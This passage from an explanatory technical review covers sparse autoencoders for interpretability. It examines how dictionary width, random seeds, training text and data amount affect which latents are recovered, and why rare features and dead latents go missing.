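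The theorem has three main assumptions. The SAE must allow K active latents per input, matching the number of active features. Its loss must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible. For any two features, at least a fixed fraction of the inputs that contain one must lack the other. Whether this third assumption holds depends on the text. If all the French texts in a sample are recipes and all the recipes are in French, no dictionary trained on that sample can separate the two features, even if the model represents them along different directions.

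The guarantee is weak in practice. In the example with a million features, the frequencies of the features beyond rank 32,768 sum to 0.34. This exceeds the most common feature's frequency of 0.1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the dictionary finds any feature. If frequencies fall as 1/rank², the guaranteed number of features grows as the square root of the dictionary's width. For 131,072 latents, that number is about 360 times an unknown constant.

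Simulations with known features gave much better results than the theorem guarantees, probably because the theorem has to cover every dictionary with a low enough loss, including badly arranged ones. In one set of simulations, Peng and colleagues generated inputs from 4,096 features, eight at a time, with weights falling as 1/rank^1.6. On average, 94 to 96 per cent of the latents in a smaller dictionary had a counterpart with a similar activation pattern in every larger one. Allowing far fewer than eight active latents per input made the activation patterns much less stable.

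### General features and their special cases

Real text often violates the third assumption because one feature implies another. Every text about jazz, for instance, is also about music. Peng and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to families of one parent feature and two children, in which the parent always occurs with exactly one child. If a family is common enough, a wide dictionary has a latent for the parent and one for each child, each active on the same inputs as its feature.

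The directions of these latents are less certain, because reconstruction error alone cannot determine a child's direction. Subtracting some of the parent's direction from the child's, and raising the parent's activation to compensate whenever the child is present, changes neither the reconstruction nor which latents are active.

Suppose the parent feature is "pet" and its children are "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has only one latent for these three features, that latent is active on all texts about pets. With two latents, the loss is lowest when one represents pet-and-dog and the other represents pet-and-cat, so no latent covers pets in general. With three, each feature can have its own latent. The general feature should therefore disappear as the dictionary grows and return as it grows further.

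Peng and colleagues found this pattern for words beginning with "a". At three widths, they chose the latent that best detected such words and measured how many words with a given second letter activated it:

| Width | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents covered most of the missing words. Interpretability researchers call this "feature splitting". The dip disappeared when the narrower dictionaries could use 128 active latents per input, as the widest ones did, instead of 32 or 64. The limit on active latents may therefore cause more of the splitting than the width does, though many researchers had expected splitting to continue as dictionaries grew.

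### Tests at widths from 512 to 131,072

Peng and colleagues ran their tests on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models that turn a whole text into a single vector. The training data were about 90 million texts, mostly questions, answers and encyclopedia passages. For each model, they trained nine dictionaries, each twice as wide as the last, and called a latent persistent if every wider dictionary had a latent pointing in a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7).

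The next table gives the share of persistent latents at three widths. The last column compares two Gemini dictionaries of the same width that differ only in the random numbers used in training.

| Width | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Shared between two runs, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

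About 70 per cent of the latents at width 4,096 had a counterpart in all five wider dictionaries. This share should be far lower if wider dictionaries simply replaced broad features with narrower ones. A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, is a loose definition of "the same direction", but two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

At width 32,768, almost half of the latents have no counterpart even in a second run on the same text. Randomness in training, rather than the change in width, may therefore explain much of the lack of persistence at that width.

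More frequent latents were more likely to persist. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more frequent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in 80 to 92 per cent of cases. The relationship was weaker in the smallest dictionaries. The recovery principle predicts that frequent latents are more likely to persist, but this result does not prove that atomic features exist. Common latents receive more training examples, which could make them more reproducible even without a fixed set of underlying features. The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts share the features common in both.

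Peng and colleagues tested the prediction about parents and children on labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, cities and living species. For each category, such as a country or a family of plants, they looked for the single latent that best detected its members. At every level of all three hierarchies, average detection was best at a width of 65,536 or 131,072.

No dictionary reliably had a latent for a city's continent until the researchers embedded a question asking which continent the city is in, rather than the city's name alone. Even when a dictionary contains a feature, the feature appears only if the input activates it.

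### When training misses the best dictionary

The argument from the loss describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from 3,200 known features and trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents each, so that every feature could have its own latent. The features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 300,000 inputs to 1 in 16. Three of the types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. The recovered features were almost entirely the most frequent ones. All four types still explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

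Both figures can be true because the most common 9 per cent of the features account for about 59 per cent of all occurrences. Rarity was not the only obstacle, since the three weaker types recovered almost none of the features even when all were equally frequent. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent under those conditions, so its fall to 43 per cent shows the effect of uneven frequencies most clearly.

Rare features are slow to learn because few inputs change their latents. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which the training algorithm is given a list of which features are active. If the frequencies of 16,384 features follow Zipf's law, the fastest-learning direction improves at least √16,384 = 128 times as fast as the slowest. Dividing each update by the feature's frequency removes this difference.

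Common features also dominate the reconstruction error, as *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes, so the error is a poor measure of how well a dictionary captures rare ones. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) proposes measuring the error separately for each feature, on the inputs where it is present, and then averaging over features. In small simulations, this average predicted how stable the dictionaries were, while the ordinary error did not. Computing it requires knowing the true features, which are unknown for real language models.

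Some of the difficulty comes from the encoder, which has to choose the active latents in a single step. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best few latents for each input. They tested this against six kinds of SAE on simulated data with 3,072 to 12,288 features and increasingly uneven frequencies. The SAEs recovered far less as the number of features grew and the frequencies became more uneven, while the search method recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. So a rare feature can be missing because of the training method even when the data contain enough examples of it. However, a dictionary with too few latents would still miss features under a better method.

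*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the assumption of a near-optimal loss. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs on simulated data in which some features occurred only together with others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no dictionary recovered all the features, and the latents typically had a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true feature. About ten times as many latents were active as there were features present, so the SAEs also violated the recovery principle's requirement of matched sparsity. The results therefore do not contradict the theorem, but they show that a good reconstruction score does not guarantee that its conditions are met.

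### Why the number of latents is not the number of features

Researchers choose the dictionary width, so only the number of latents in use is a measurement. Shi and colleagues point out that this number describes only how much of the dictionary the SAE uses.

The number of latents can exceed the number of features because several latents can share a continuous feature, which Michaud and colleagues call "tiling". They trained SAEs on points spread evenly around a circle, which has one intrinsic dimension. Each latent was active on one arc of the circle, a broad arc with 4 latents and a short one with 24. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to dozens of them, because shorter arcs allow a sparser and more accurate description.

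In a full dictionary, tiling a common continuous feature with extra latents competes with learning rarer features. Each extra latent reduces the error slightly on many tokens, while a latent for a new, rare feature reduces it more but on very few tokens.

For an illustration, suppose that the most common feature is continuous and present on 10 per cent of the tokens. Doubling its latents reduces its remaining error by 7 per cent (the error falls as 1/n^0.1 for n latents). Every other feature needs one latent, all features have the same size, and the sparsity penalty is negligible. The best way to divide 32,768 latents depends on how quickly the frequencies of the other features fall:

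| Frequency of the feature at rank r | Latents tiling the continuous feature | Other features found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/r | about 1,500 | about 31,300 |
| 0.1/r^1.5 | about 25,000 | about 7,800 |

In the second row, rare features occur so seldom that dividing the continuous feature further usually reduces error more than representing another rare feature. Michaud and colleagues assume that feature frequencies fall as 1/rank^s and that the error of a continuous feature with n latents falls as 1/n^t. They derive that tiling takes up a growing share of the dictionary when t is less than s − 1. The number of features found then grows only as the width to the power (1 + t)/s. In one of their simulations, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

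They do not claim that real SAEs behave this way. To estimate s, they measured how quickly latents' activation frequencies fall with rank in two Gemma dictionaries, and found exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. They interpret these as meaning that s − 1 is about 0.5 to 0.7, but by their formula the exponents equal s. In that case s − 1 is negative and tiling would not take over. The estimate is uncertain either way, because tiling would change how often latents are active.

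The strongest evidence against runaway tiling comes from varying a feature's strength, which was constant on the circle but can vary in a language model. When Michaud and colleagues let it vary, extra latents stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension. They also searched one Gemma dictionary for latents with nearly identical directions, a sign of heavy tiling, and found only a few dozen, each paired with a latent that never fired. Modest tiling does occur in real models. For example, a family of sparse features covers the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

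Feature splitting also raises the count. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in a dictionary of 1 million latents, two in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million dictionary. Other latents in the larger dictionaries, such as a group for earthquakes, had no nearby counterpart in the smallest. The extra latents therefore include both new concepts and finer divisions of old ones, and the total does not show how many there are of each.

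Even an easily interpretable latent may reflect little of the model's structure. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b while forcing each latent's direction to stay close to a random starting direction. These restricted SAEs scored almost the same as fully trained ones on an automated test of interpretability, so a good score on such a test is not enough to show that each latent is a feature.

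Sometimes the count also depends on the definition of a feature. Peng and colleagues gave the Gemini embedding model all 366 dates of the year and identified twelve latents related to months in the widest dictionary. The activations of these latents were enough to reproduce the geometry of the dates in the model. A researcher could count twelve atomic features here, or one feature if the time of year is treated as a single continuous variable.

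## The same model examined with different text

If a dictionary contains mainly the features that are common in its training text, two dictionaries trained on different texts should differ even when the model is the same. Some researchers test this by comparing how well each dictionary reconstructs the model's activations, and others by counting how many latents the dictionaries share.

### Web text and chat

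In an early experiment from 2024, researchers trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot model from Alibaba. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a general collection of web and other text, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots. The researchers kept all other settings the same and put the Pile text into the chatbot's conversation format so that the format would match.

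They then tested both dictionaries on both kinds of text:

| Training text | Test text | Active latents per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.2% |

On the kind of text it wasn't trained on, each dictionary explained about six percentage points less of the variance, even though more of its latents were active. The loss is modest, and someone who saw only this table might conclude that the choice of text hardly matters.

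But the difference is much larger for particular concepts than it is on average. One example is refusal, which chatbots learn so that they can decline harmful requests. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" in such models by averaging the activations at the end of harmful instructions and subtracting the average for harmless ones. The researchers ranked each dictionary's latents by how differently they responded to the two kinds of instruction, then approximated the refusal direction as closely as they could with a weighted sum of the top-ranked ones. One latent from the chat dictionary did at least as well as 32 from the web dictionary.

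In the chat dictionary, the two top-ranked latents were active at the end of harmful requests, and the third was active at the end of harmless ones. In the web dictionary, the top latent was often active at the end of the assistant's reply, and the second was active on line breaks, often in texts about chemistry. The researchers suspected that web text often mentions harmful things but rarely contains harmful requests, so a latent for such requests would reduce the loss very little.

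This result matches the predicted loss from omission, p × a². Unlike the experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, this one separates p from a. Both dictionaries come from the same model, so a harmful request has the same a for both, and only p differs.

The researchers trained a third dictionary on only the users' instructions from the chats. It reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web dictionary did, although it was trained on 100 million tokens and the web dictionary on 400 million. So the kind of text mattered more here than the amount. However, the researchers trained only one SAE on each dataset, so some of the differences may come from the random numbers used in training.

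In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025), O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on an even narrower domain, about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using two of Google's Gemma 2 models. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than SAEs of the same width from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection trained on general text. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained on general text has few latents left for medicine. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the text, because the training procedure and the number of tokens also differed.

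### Changing the text or changing the model

Developers usually make a chatbot by taking a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, and training it further on conversations. Refusal comes mostly from this further training, so one might expect to need the chatbot's activations to find it.

To check this, the researchers who studied Qwen trained two more SAEs on the base version of the model. The SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with web text. It also had a latent closer to that direction than any in the other SAE, so for refusal, the text mattered more than the version of the model.

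One explanation is that further training changes when features are active more than it changes which features exist. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on web text at three depths in each base model, then changed the text and the model one at a time. Switching from web text to chats added about 5 per cent of unexplained variance, and switching from the base model to the chatbot added another 2 to 3 per cent. Neither change added much for the Qwen models, probably because their base versions had already been trained on many conversations.

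A dictionary could transfer this well just because the two versions have nearly identical activations. Galichin and colleagues therefore gave both versions the same web text and looked only at tokens whose activations clearly differed (a cosine below 0.9), which made up 13 to 17 per cent of all tokens, depending on the depth. On these tokens, the dictionary's squared error on the chatbot's activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so the dictionary captured some of what the further training had changed.

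The two versions also differed in which latents were active. The number of latents active in both versions, divided by the number active in either, was 0.1 to 0.5. The SAEs allow 100 active latents per token, so roughly 18 to 67 of the 100 were the same. Galichin and colleagues also listed the 64 latents that responded most strongly to harmful rather than harmless instructions in each version of one Gemma model. Only five latents were on both lists. The other 59 on the chatbot's list came from a dictionary trained on the base model, but they distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones much better in the chatbot.

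This is good evidence that further training changes when existing features are active. It is weaker evidence that few new features appear, because a dictionary trained on the base model cannot have a latent for a feature that only the chatbot has. Such a feature would show up only as unexplained variance. In the Gemma model, the best combination of the 64 latents had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, which accounts for about a quarter of its squared length. The remainder of the direction could be new features, or old ones too rare in web text for the dictionary to learn.

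The Qwen experiment supports the second possibility for refusal, because a dictionary from the base model did better when trained on chats. But Galichin and colleagues also describe work that trained one dictionary on both versions of a model at once and found concepts specific to the chatbot, including apologies and the use of tools. Both effects may occur, and the reconstruction scores do not show how much each contributes.

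Two versions of a model can represent the same features and still give different feature counts on the same text, because the features are active at different rates. If a feature is active on one token in a million in the base model and one in a thousand in the chatbot, a count based on a small sample would probably include it for the chatbot but not for the base model.

### Searching a dictionary with one set of questions

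The choice of text also affects which latents researchers identify as relevant in a finished dictionary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues searched for latents that indicate whether a question is answerable. They used the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries available for a Gemma 2 chatbot, with about 131,000 latents each.

They chose the best latents on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset in which each question comes with a passage that may or may not contain the answer. They then tested the same latents on four other datasets. One had similar questions and another had yes/no questions. The third contained equations, some with an undefined variable, and the fourth contained questions about the ages of famous and unknown people.

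On SQuAD, the best single latents were right about 80 per cent of the time. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's full activations, reached about 90 per cent. On the other datasets, several latents did well on the equations and a few did well on the questions about people, but they did badly on the yes/no questions. The probe did badly on the questions about people. According to the conference abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, the latents' performance outside SQuAD ranged from almost random to better than the probes.

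The dictionary sometimes contained a suitable latent even when transfer was poor. In one layer, Heindrich and colleagues searched directly on the yes/no questions, the equations and the questions about people, and found good latents that differed from those selected using SQuAD. Combining several of the SQuAD latents raised the score on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets. Most results were worse when they searched with the yes/no questions instead of SQuAD.

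The model may use different features to detect an undefined variable and an unfamiliar name, rather than a single feature for answerability. If so, a researcher who searched with SQuAD alone would find only some of the relevant latents and could mistake them for a general representation of answerability.

### Dictionaries from five mixtures of text

The most direct way to see how text affects a dictionary is to match its latents with those of a dictionary trained on different text. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* tested the recovery principle this way, using five mixtures of text. One contained all the training data, including a large multilingual collection. Two split the other twelve datasets by whether they drew on Wikipedia, and the last two split the same twelve at random.

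Peng and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 latents for each mixture and each of the two embedding models. They paired latents one-to-one between SAEs trained on different mixtures, counting a pair as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7, and chose the pairing with the most matches. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the latents had a match in an SAE trained on another mixture. For the principal components of the same data, at most 15 per cent had a match, with a median of 1 per cent.

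The comparison with PCA shows that the similarity of the texts does not fully explain the agreement, because PCA used the same texts. But if two principal components have nearly equal variances, a small change in the data can rotate them through a large angle within the plane they share. The embeddings have 3,072 or 4,096 components, and many of the weaker ones probably have similar variances. Two mixtures could therefore give very different components but almost the same participation ratio, which depends only on the eigenvalues.

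The high end of the 26 to 59 per cent range may partly reflect text that the mixtures share. The full mixture contains all the others. The Wikipedia mixture and one of the random mixtures share three datasets, which make up 74 per cent of the Wikipedia mixture. Eight of the ten possible pairs have at least one dataset in common. The exceptions are the two halves of the Wikipedia division and the two halves of the random division.

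For these two pairs, Peng and colleagues also checked whether common latents matched more often. They measured how often each latent was active in each mixture and took the lower value. A randomly chosen matched latent had a higher value than a randomly chosen unmatched one 84 to 93 per cent of the time. This supports the recovery principle's prediction that dictionaries share the features that are common in both texts.

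Other matching rules gave similar results. Peng and colleagues matched latents by when they were active instead of by their directions, and 22 to 61 per cent had a match. When they accepted only pairs in which neither latent had another possible partner, the share was 25 to 57 per cent.

Two Gemini runs on the same text shared 87 per cent of their latents at a width of 4,096 and 54.5 per cent at 32,768. The mixtures, which shared 59 per cent, were tested at a width between these two, so chance alone could account for much of their disagreement.

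### The same text with a different random seed

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which the researcher can reproduce by setting a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained every SAE in their main experiment on the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile, in the same order, and changed only the seed.

Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions, which determine when each latent is active, and once using the decoder directions. They called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

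By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42 per cent of their latents, while two with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared 30 per cent. On Pythia, the overlap fell when the dictionary was wider or could use more latents per token, and rose with longer training. SAEs with the classic penalty also overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which directly limit how many latents are active.

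Adding more seeds reduced the disagreement only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That is about 11,500 latents per dictionary, or 103,000 in total, more than three times the width of a single dictionary. The count of distinct latents across runs therefore depends heavily on the number of runs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of each latent separately. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

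The unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. Removing stable latents damaged reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio Gerasimov and colleagues chose to compensate for the difference in frequency. Together, the unstable latents from one run occupied nearly the same part of the activation space as those from another, so the runs seem to divide up the same region in different ways.

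How often a latent is active predicts its stability only on average. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents usually reappeared in all the other dictionaries, and the rarest usually appeared in none of them. But quite a few latents without a counterpart were active more often than widely shared ones.

Agreement between seeds also depends on the training text. In *FaithfulSAE* (2025), Cho, Oh and colleagues let each model write its own training text, starting from an empty prompt. They compared this text with instruction datasets that the Pythia models had not been trained on:

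| Training text | Latents shared by two seeds, Pythia 1.4B | Latents shared by two seeds, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71% | 29% |
| Alpaca | 71% | 22% |
| Open-Instruct | 71% | 22% |
| FLAN | 61% | 13% |

Cho and colleagues expected text unlike the model's training data to make the dictionaries less stable, and the results for FLAN fit this. However, ordinary web text gave higher agreement than the model's own text in nine of ten comparisons, which covered five models and two collections of web text. Cho and colleagues think web text is varied enough to cover what these models have learned.

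So agreement between seeds on one text cannot simply be used as the baseline for another. On Pythia 2.8B, two dictionaries trained on the same FLAN text with different seeds would agree on 13 per cent of their latents. If a FLAN dictionary matched 13 per cent of the latents in a dictionary trained on another text, that would be no worse than its agreement with a second FLAN run.

### Text and seed compared by the same rule

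*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* measured the effects of the text and the seed in the same way, in experiments on GPT-2 small with dictionaries of 12,288 latents. A latent counted as matched if its decoder direction was similar enough to the closest one in the other dictionary, so several latents could match the same one.

| What differed | Latents matched |
|---|---|
| Text: TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |
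| Text: TinyStories and the Pile | 11% |
| Text: OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| Text: OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| Text: the Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| Number of active latents | 33–56% |
| Type of SAE | 43–60% |
| Seed | 55–56% |

TinyStories is a collection of simple, computer-written children's stories, while the others consist largely of web text. Dictionaries trained on TinyStories overlapped least with those trained on the web collections, as one would expect if a dictionary reflects the range of its text. But dictionaries trained on two broad web collections still shared less than 30 per cent of their latents, about half as many as dictionaries trained on the same text with different seeds.

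This is the clearest evidence that changing the text has an effect beyond chance, because the model, width and matching rule were the same throughout. Different starting weights did not cause the low agreement, since the dictionaries in the text comparisons used the same seed. However, the evidence comes from only one small model, and the seed comparison used only one pair of seeds for each of two texts.

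The same experiments confirmed that dictionary width affects agreement between seeds. With 3,072 latents instead of 12,288, the share of matched latents rose from about 55 per cent to between 71 and 83 per cent, depending on the text.

### Less text from the same source

The amount of text sampled can also change the dictionary an SAE learns, even when the source stays the same. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. All the text came from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They tested three language models and four types of SAE.

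Reconstruction was good even with relatively few tokens. Ghosh and colleagues measured how much of its ability to predict the next token the model keeps when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. For one dictionary of 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the score was 0.993 with 5 million randomly chosen tokens and 0.995 with 500 million.

The latents themselves took much longer to stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's rule to match the latents from each smaller run with those from the run on 500 million tokens. The table shows their results for two types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" means the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and "strict match" means both cosines also exceed 0.7.

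| Tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

At 5 million tokens, two thirds of the BatchTopK latents had the same partner by both measures, but only one in 45 was a strict match. Agreement between the measures is weak evidence that a latent and its partner mean the same thing. In one ReLU example with medium similarity, the latent from the small run was active on words about cancer and other diseases, while its partner was active on mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both latents were active on comparisons such as "more than".

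Reconstruction converges much earlier partly because rare features contribute little to the average error. A feature present on one token in a million occurs about five times in 5 million tokens and about 500 times in 500 million, so the small run is unlikely to learn it. Another reason is that dictionaries with different directions can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, as the seed experiments show.

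Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the smaller and larger runs will recover the same directions under certain conditions. Two of these conditions are that training reaches the best possible dictionary and that all the best dictionaries contain the same directions. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to training runs that settle on different solutions. If they are right, more text alone will not necessarily make dictionaries agree.

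The choice of tokens matters as well as their number. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that seeks diversity by repeatedly adding the activation farthest from those already selected. This method favours unusual activations, including very long ones. At 5 million tokens on Gemma-2-2B, the activations it selected were on average 29 per cent longer than those in the full stream, while random selection left the average unchanged.

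Random selection gave better reconstruction. The dictionary that scored 0.993 with 5 million random tokens scored 0.985 with the diverse selection. But diverse selection produced latents that were easier to describe in 79 per cent of comparisons. This was measured with an automated test in which a language model describes each latent and then uses the description to predict when the latent is active. Diverse selection overrepresents unusual activations relative to their frequency in the text, so it changes the input distribution even though the source is the same.

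### What a fair comparison requires

To isolate the effect of the text, an experimenter has to keep the model, layer, dictionary width, SAE type and number of active latents the same. The formatting should also match, as it did in the Qwen experiment, and so should the amount of text and the length of training, which are easy to confuse. In the test with five mixtures, every SAE trained on about 2 billion embeddings, but the mixtures ranged from 20 million to 90 million embeddings, so training went through the smallest about 100 times and the largest about 23 times.

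Holding the seed constant is not enough, because SAEs that start from the same random weights may end up more alike for that reason alone. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and they think an earlier study's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers probably depended on this. A shared seed may also have raised the percentages that Ghosh and colleagues report. In two of their three example pairs, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights.

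A better design is to train several SAEs with different seeds on each text, then use one matching rule to measure agreement within text A, within text B and between the two. The agreement between texts is hard to interpret without the other two measurements. For example, 30 per cent of the latents might match between texts. If two seeds on the same text also agree on 30 per cent, the change of text had no visible effect. If they agree on 60 per cent, the change of text halved the agreement.

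The published percentages cannot fill this gap, because they come from different models, widths and matching rules:

| Study and model | What differed | Which directions must match | Latents matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Seed | Encoder and decoder, one-to-one | 30% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Gemini embeddings | Seed | Decoder, one-to-one | 54.5–92% |
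| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Seed | Decoder, closest latent | 75% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, both embedding models | Text | Decoder, one-to-one | 26–59% |
| *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, GPT-2 small | Text | Decoder, closest latent | 6–29% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B BatchTopK | Amount of text | Encoder and decoder, one-to-one | 2–29% |

The four-point difference between the 26 per cent for different mixtures and the 30 per cent for different seeds on Llama, for example, does not measure the effect of changing the text. The 26 per cent figure comes from embedding models and dictionaries of 16,384 latents, and the 30 per cent figure from a language model and dictionaries eight times as wide. The 30 per cent figure also requires the encoders to match.

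Some matching rules affect the share of matched latents more than others. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share whether they paired latents one-to-one or matched each to its closest counterpart, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. Requiring the encoders to match can make more difference, since encoder directions matched less often than decoder directions in the GPT-2 small experiments. The similarity threshold can have the largest effect. Without it, the match between Ghosh and colleagues' smallest and largest BatchTopK runs would be 66.6 per cent instead of 2.2 per cent.

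On GPT-2 small, dictionaries trained on OpenWebText and TinyStories matched on 15 per cent of latents, while dictionaries trained on the same text from two different seeds matched on about 55 per cent. Although both figures come from the same study and the same rule, the gap between them does not exactly measure the effect of the text. The dictionaries trained on different texts started from the same weights, which may have raised their agreement. If their seeds had also differed, the 15 per cent could have been lower.

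## Features that rarely or never fire on the sample

Researchers can compare two dictionaries only by the latents they contain, so a feature missing from both does not affect the percentages. Searching for the feature directly may also be inconclusive. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, lists four possible reasons for a failed search: the part of the model examined, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data and the encoder. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) mentions one encoder problem, which is that latents learned from passages of one length can fail on longer passages.

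### Four situations that look the same

Suppose a researcher runs a sample of text through a model and its SAE and sees no activation where one might expect it. Four situations could produce this result:

| Situation | Can some text activate it? | Does the dictionary have a latent? | What more text would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent dead because training failed | No | Yes, but a useless one | Nothing |
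| Latent that fires rarely | Yes | Yes | Eventually, an activation |
| Silent feature without a latent | Yes | No | Nothing, unless the researcher also trains a new SAE |
| Direction that no input activates | No | Possibly | Nothing |

Interpretability researchers call a latent dead if it never activates on the data examined. The label therefore covers both latents that training left unable to activate and latents whose feature was absent from the sample. A latent that is dead on a sample of a million tokens may fire on a sample of a hundred million.

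Usually, no input activates a randomly chosen direction. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 320 million tokens of web text for activations that resembled random directions in the language model Qwen3.6-27B. The best match for each direction had a cosine of about 0.065 on average, or an angle of about 86 degrees.

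A silent feature without a latent is the hardest of the four to notice, since there is nothing in the dictionary to count.

### Why rare features are slow to learn

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* shows that when an isolated feature is present on a fraction ρ of inputs, the average update to its latent's direction is proportional to ρ. After t training steps with learning rate η, the remaining error has shrunk by a factor of e^(−ηρt). A feature on one token in 100,000 therefore needs 10,000 times as many steps as a feature on one token in ten to reduce its error by the same proportion.

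Many researchers train SAEs with Adam, an optimiser that enlarges the updates of parameters with small gradients. For 16,384 features, this narrows the gap from at least 16,384-fold under plain gradient descent to the figure given earlier, at least 128-fold.

The same paper introduces BeFOND, a method designed to compensate for frequency. On a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 features and the same number of latents, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of the features better than any SAE in the comparison. The gain may not come entirely from faster learning, because BeFOND also replaces the encoder with a repeated search for the latents that best explain each input.

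### How latents die and how researchers revive them

Latents that rarely fire learn slowly, and those that never fire, called dead latents, get no ordinary updates. Many latents are dead before training starts. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes identical SAEs that had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72 per cent on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structure.

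The paper traces the difference to a few dimensions of the activation space with unusually large values. Suppose that every activation has a value of 10 along one axis and otherwise varies by about 1. Latents start with random weights. If one latent has a weight of 0.5 on that axis, the axis adds 5 to its input on every token. If another has a weight of −0.5, the axis subtracts 5. The variation of about 1 is too small to change the sign, so the first latent is always on and the second is always off.

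In TopK SAEs, a latent can also die because it is never among the k strongest. A latent whose input is always negative recovers only as the SAE's bias, a constant that the encoder subtracts or adds, slowly absorbs the shared offset.

Researchers often add a loss term to speed up the recovery of dead latents. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version, which trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error the active ones leave. Another remedy is to replace dead latents during training. Neither is reliable. In the SAEs on AlphaFold3, 72 per cent of latents were dead, even though these SAEs had the same auxiliary losses as those on GPT-2.

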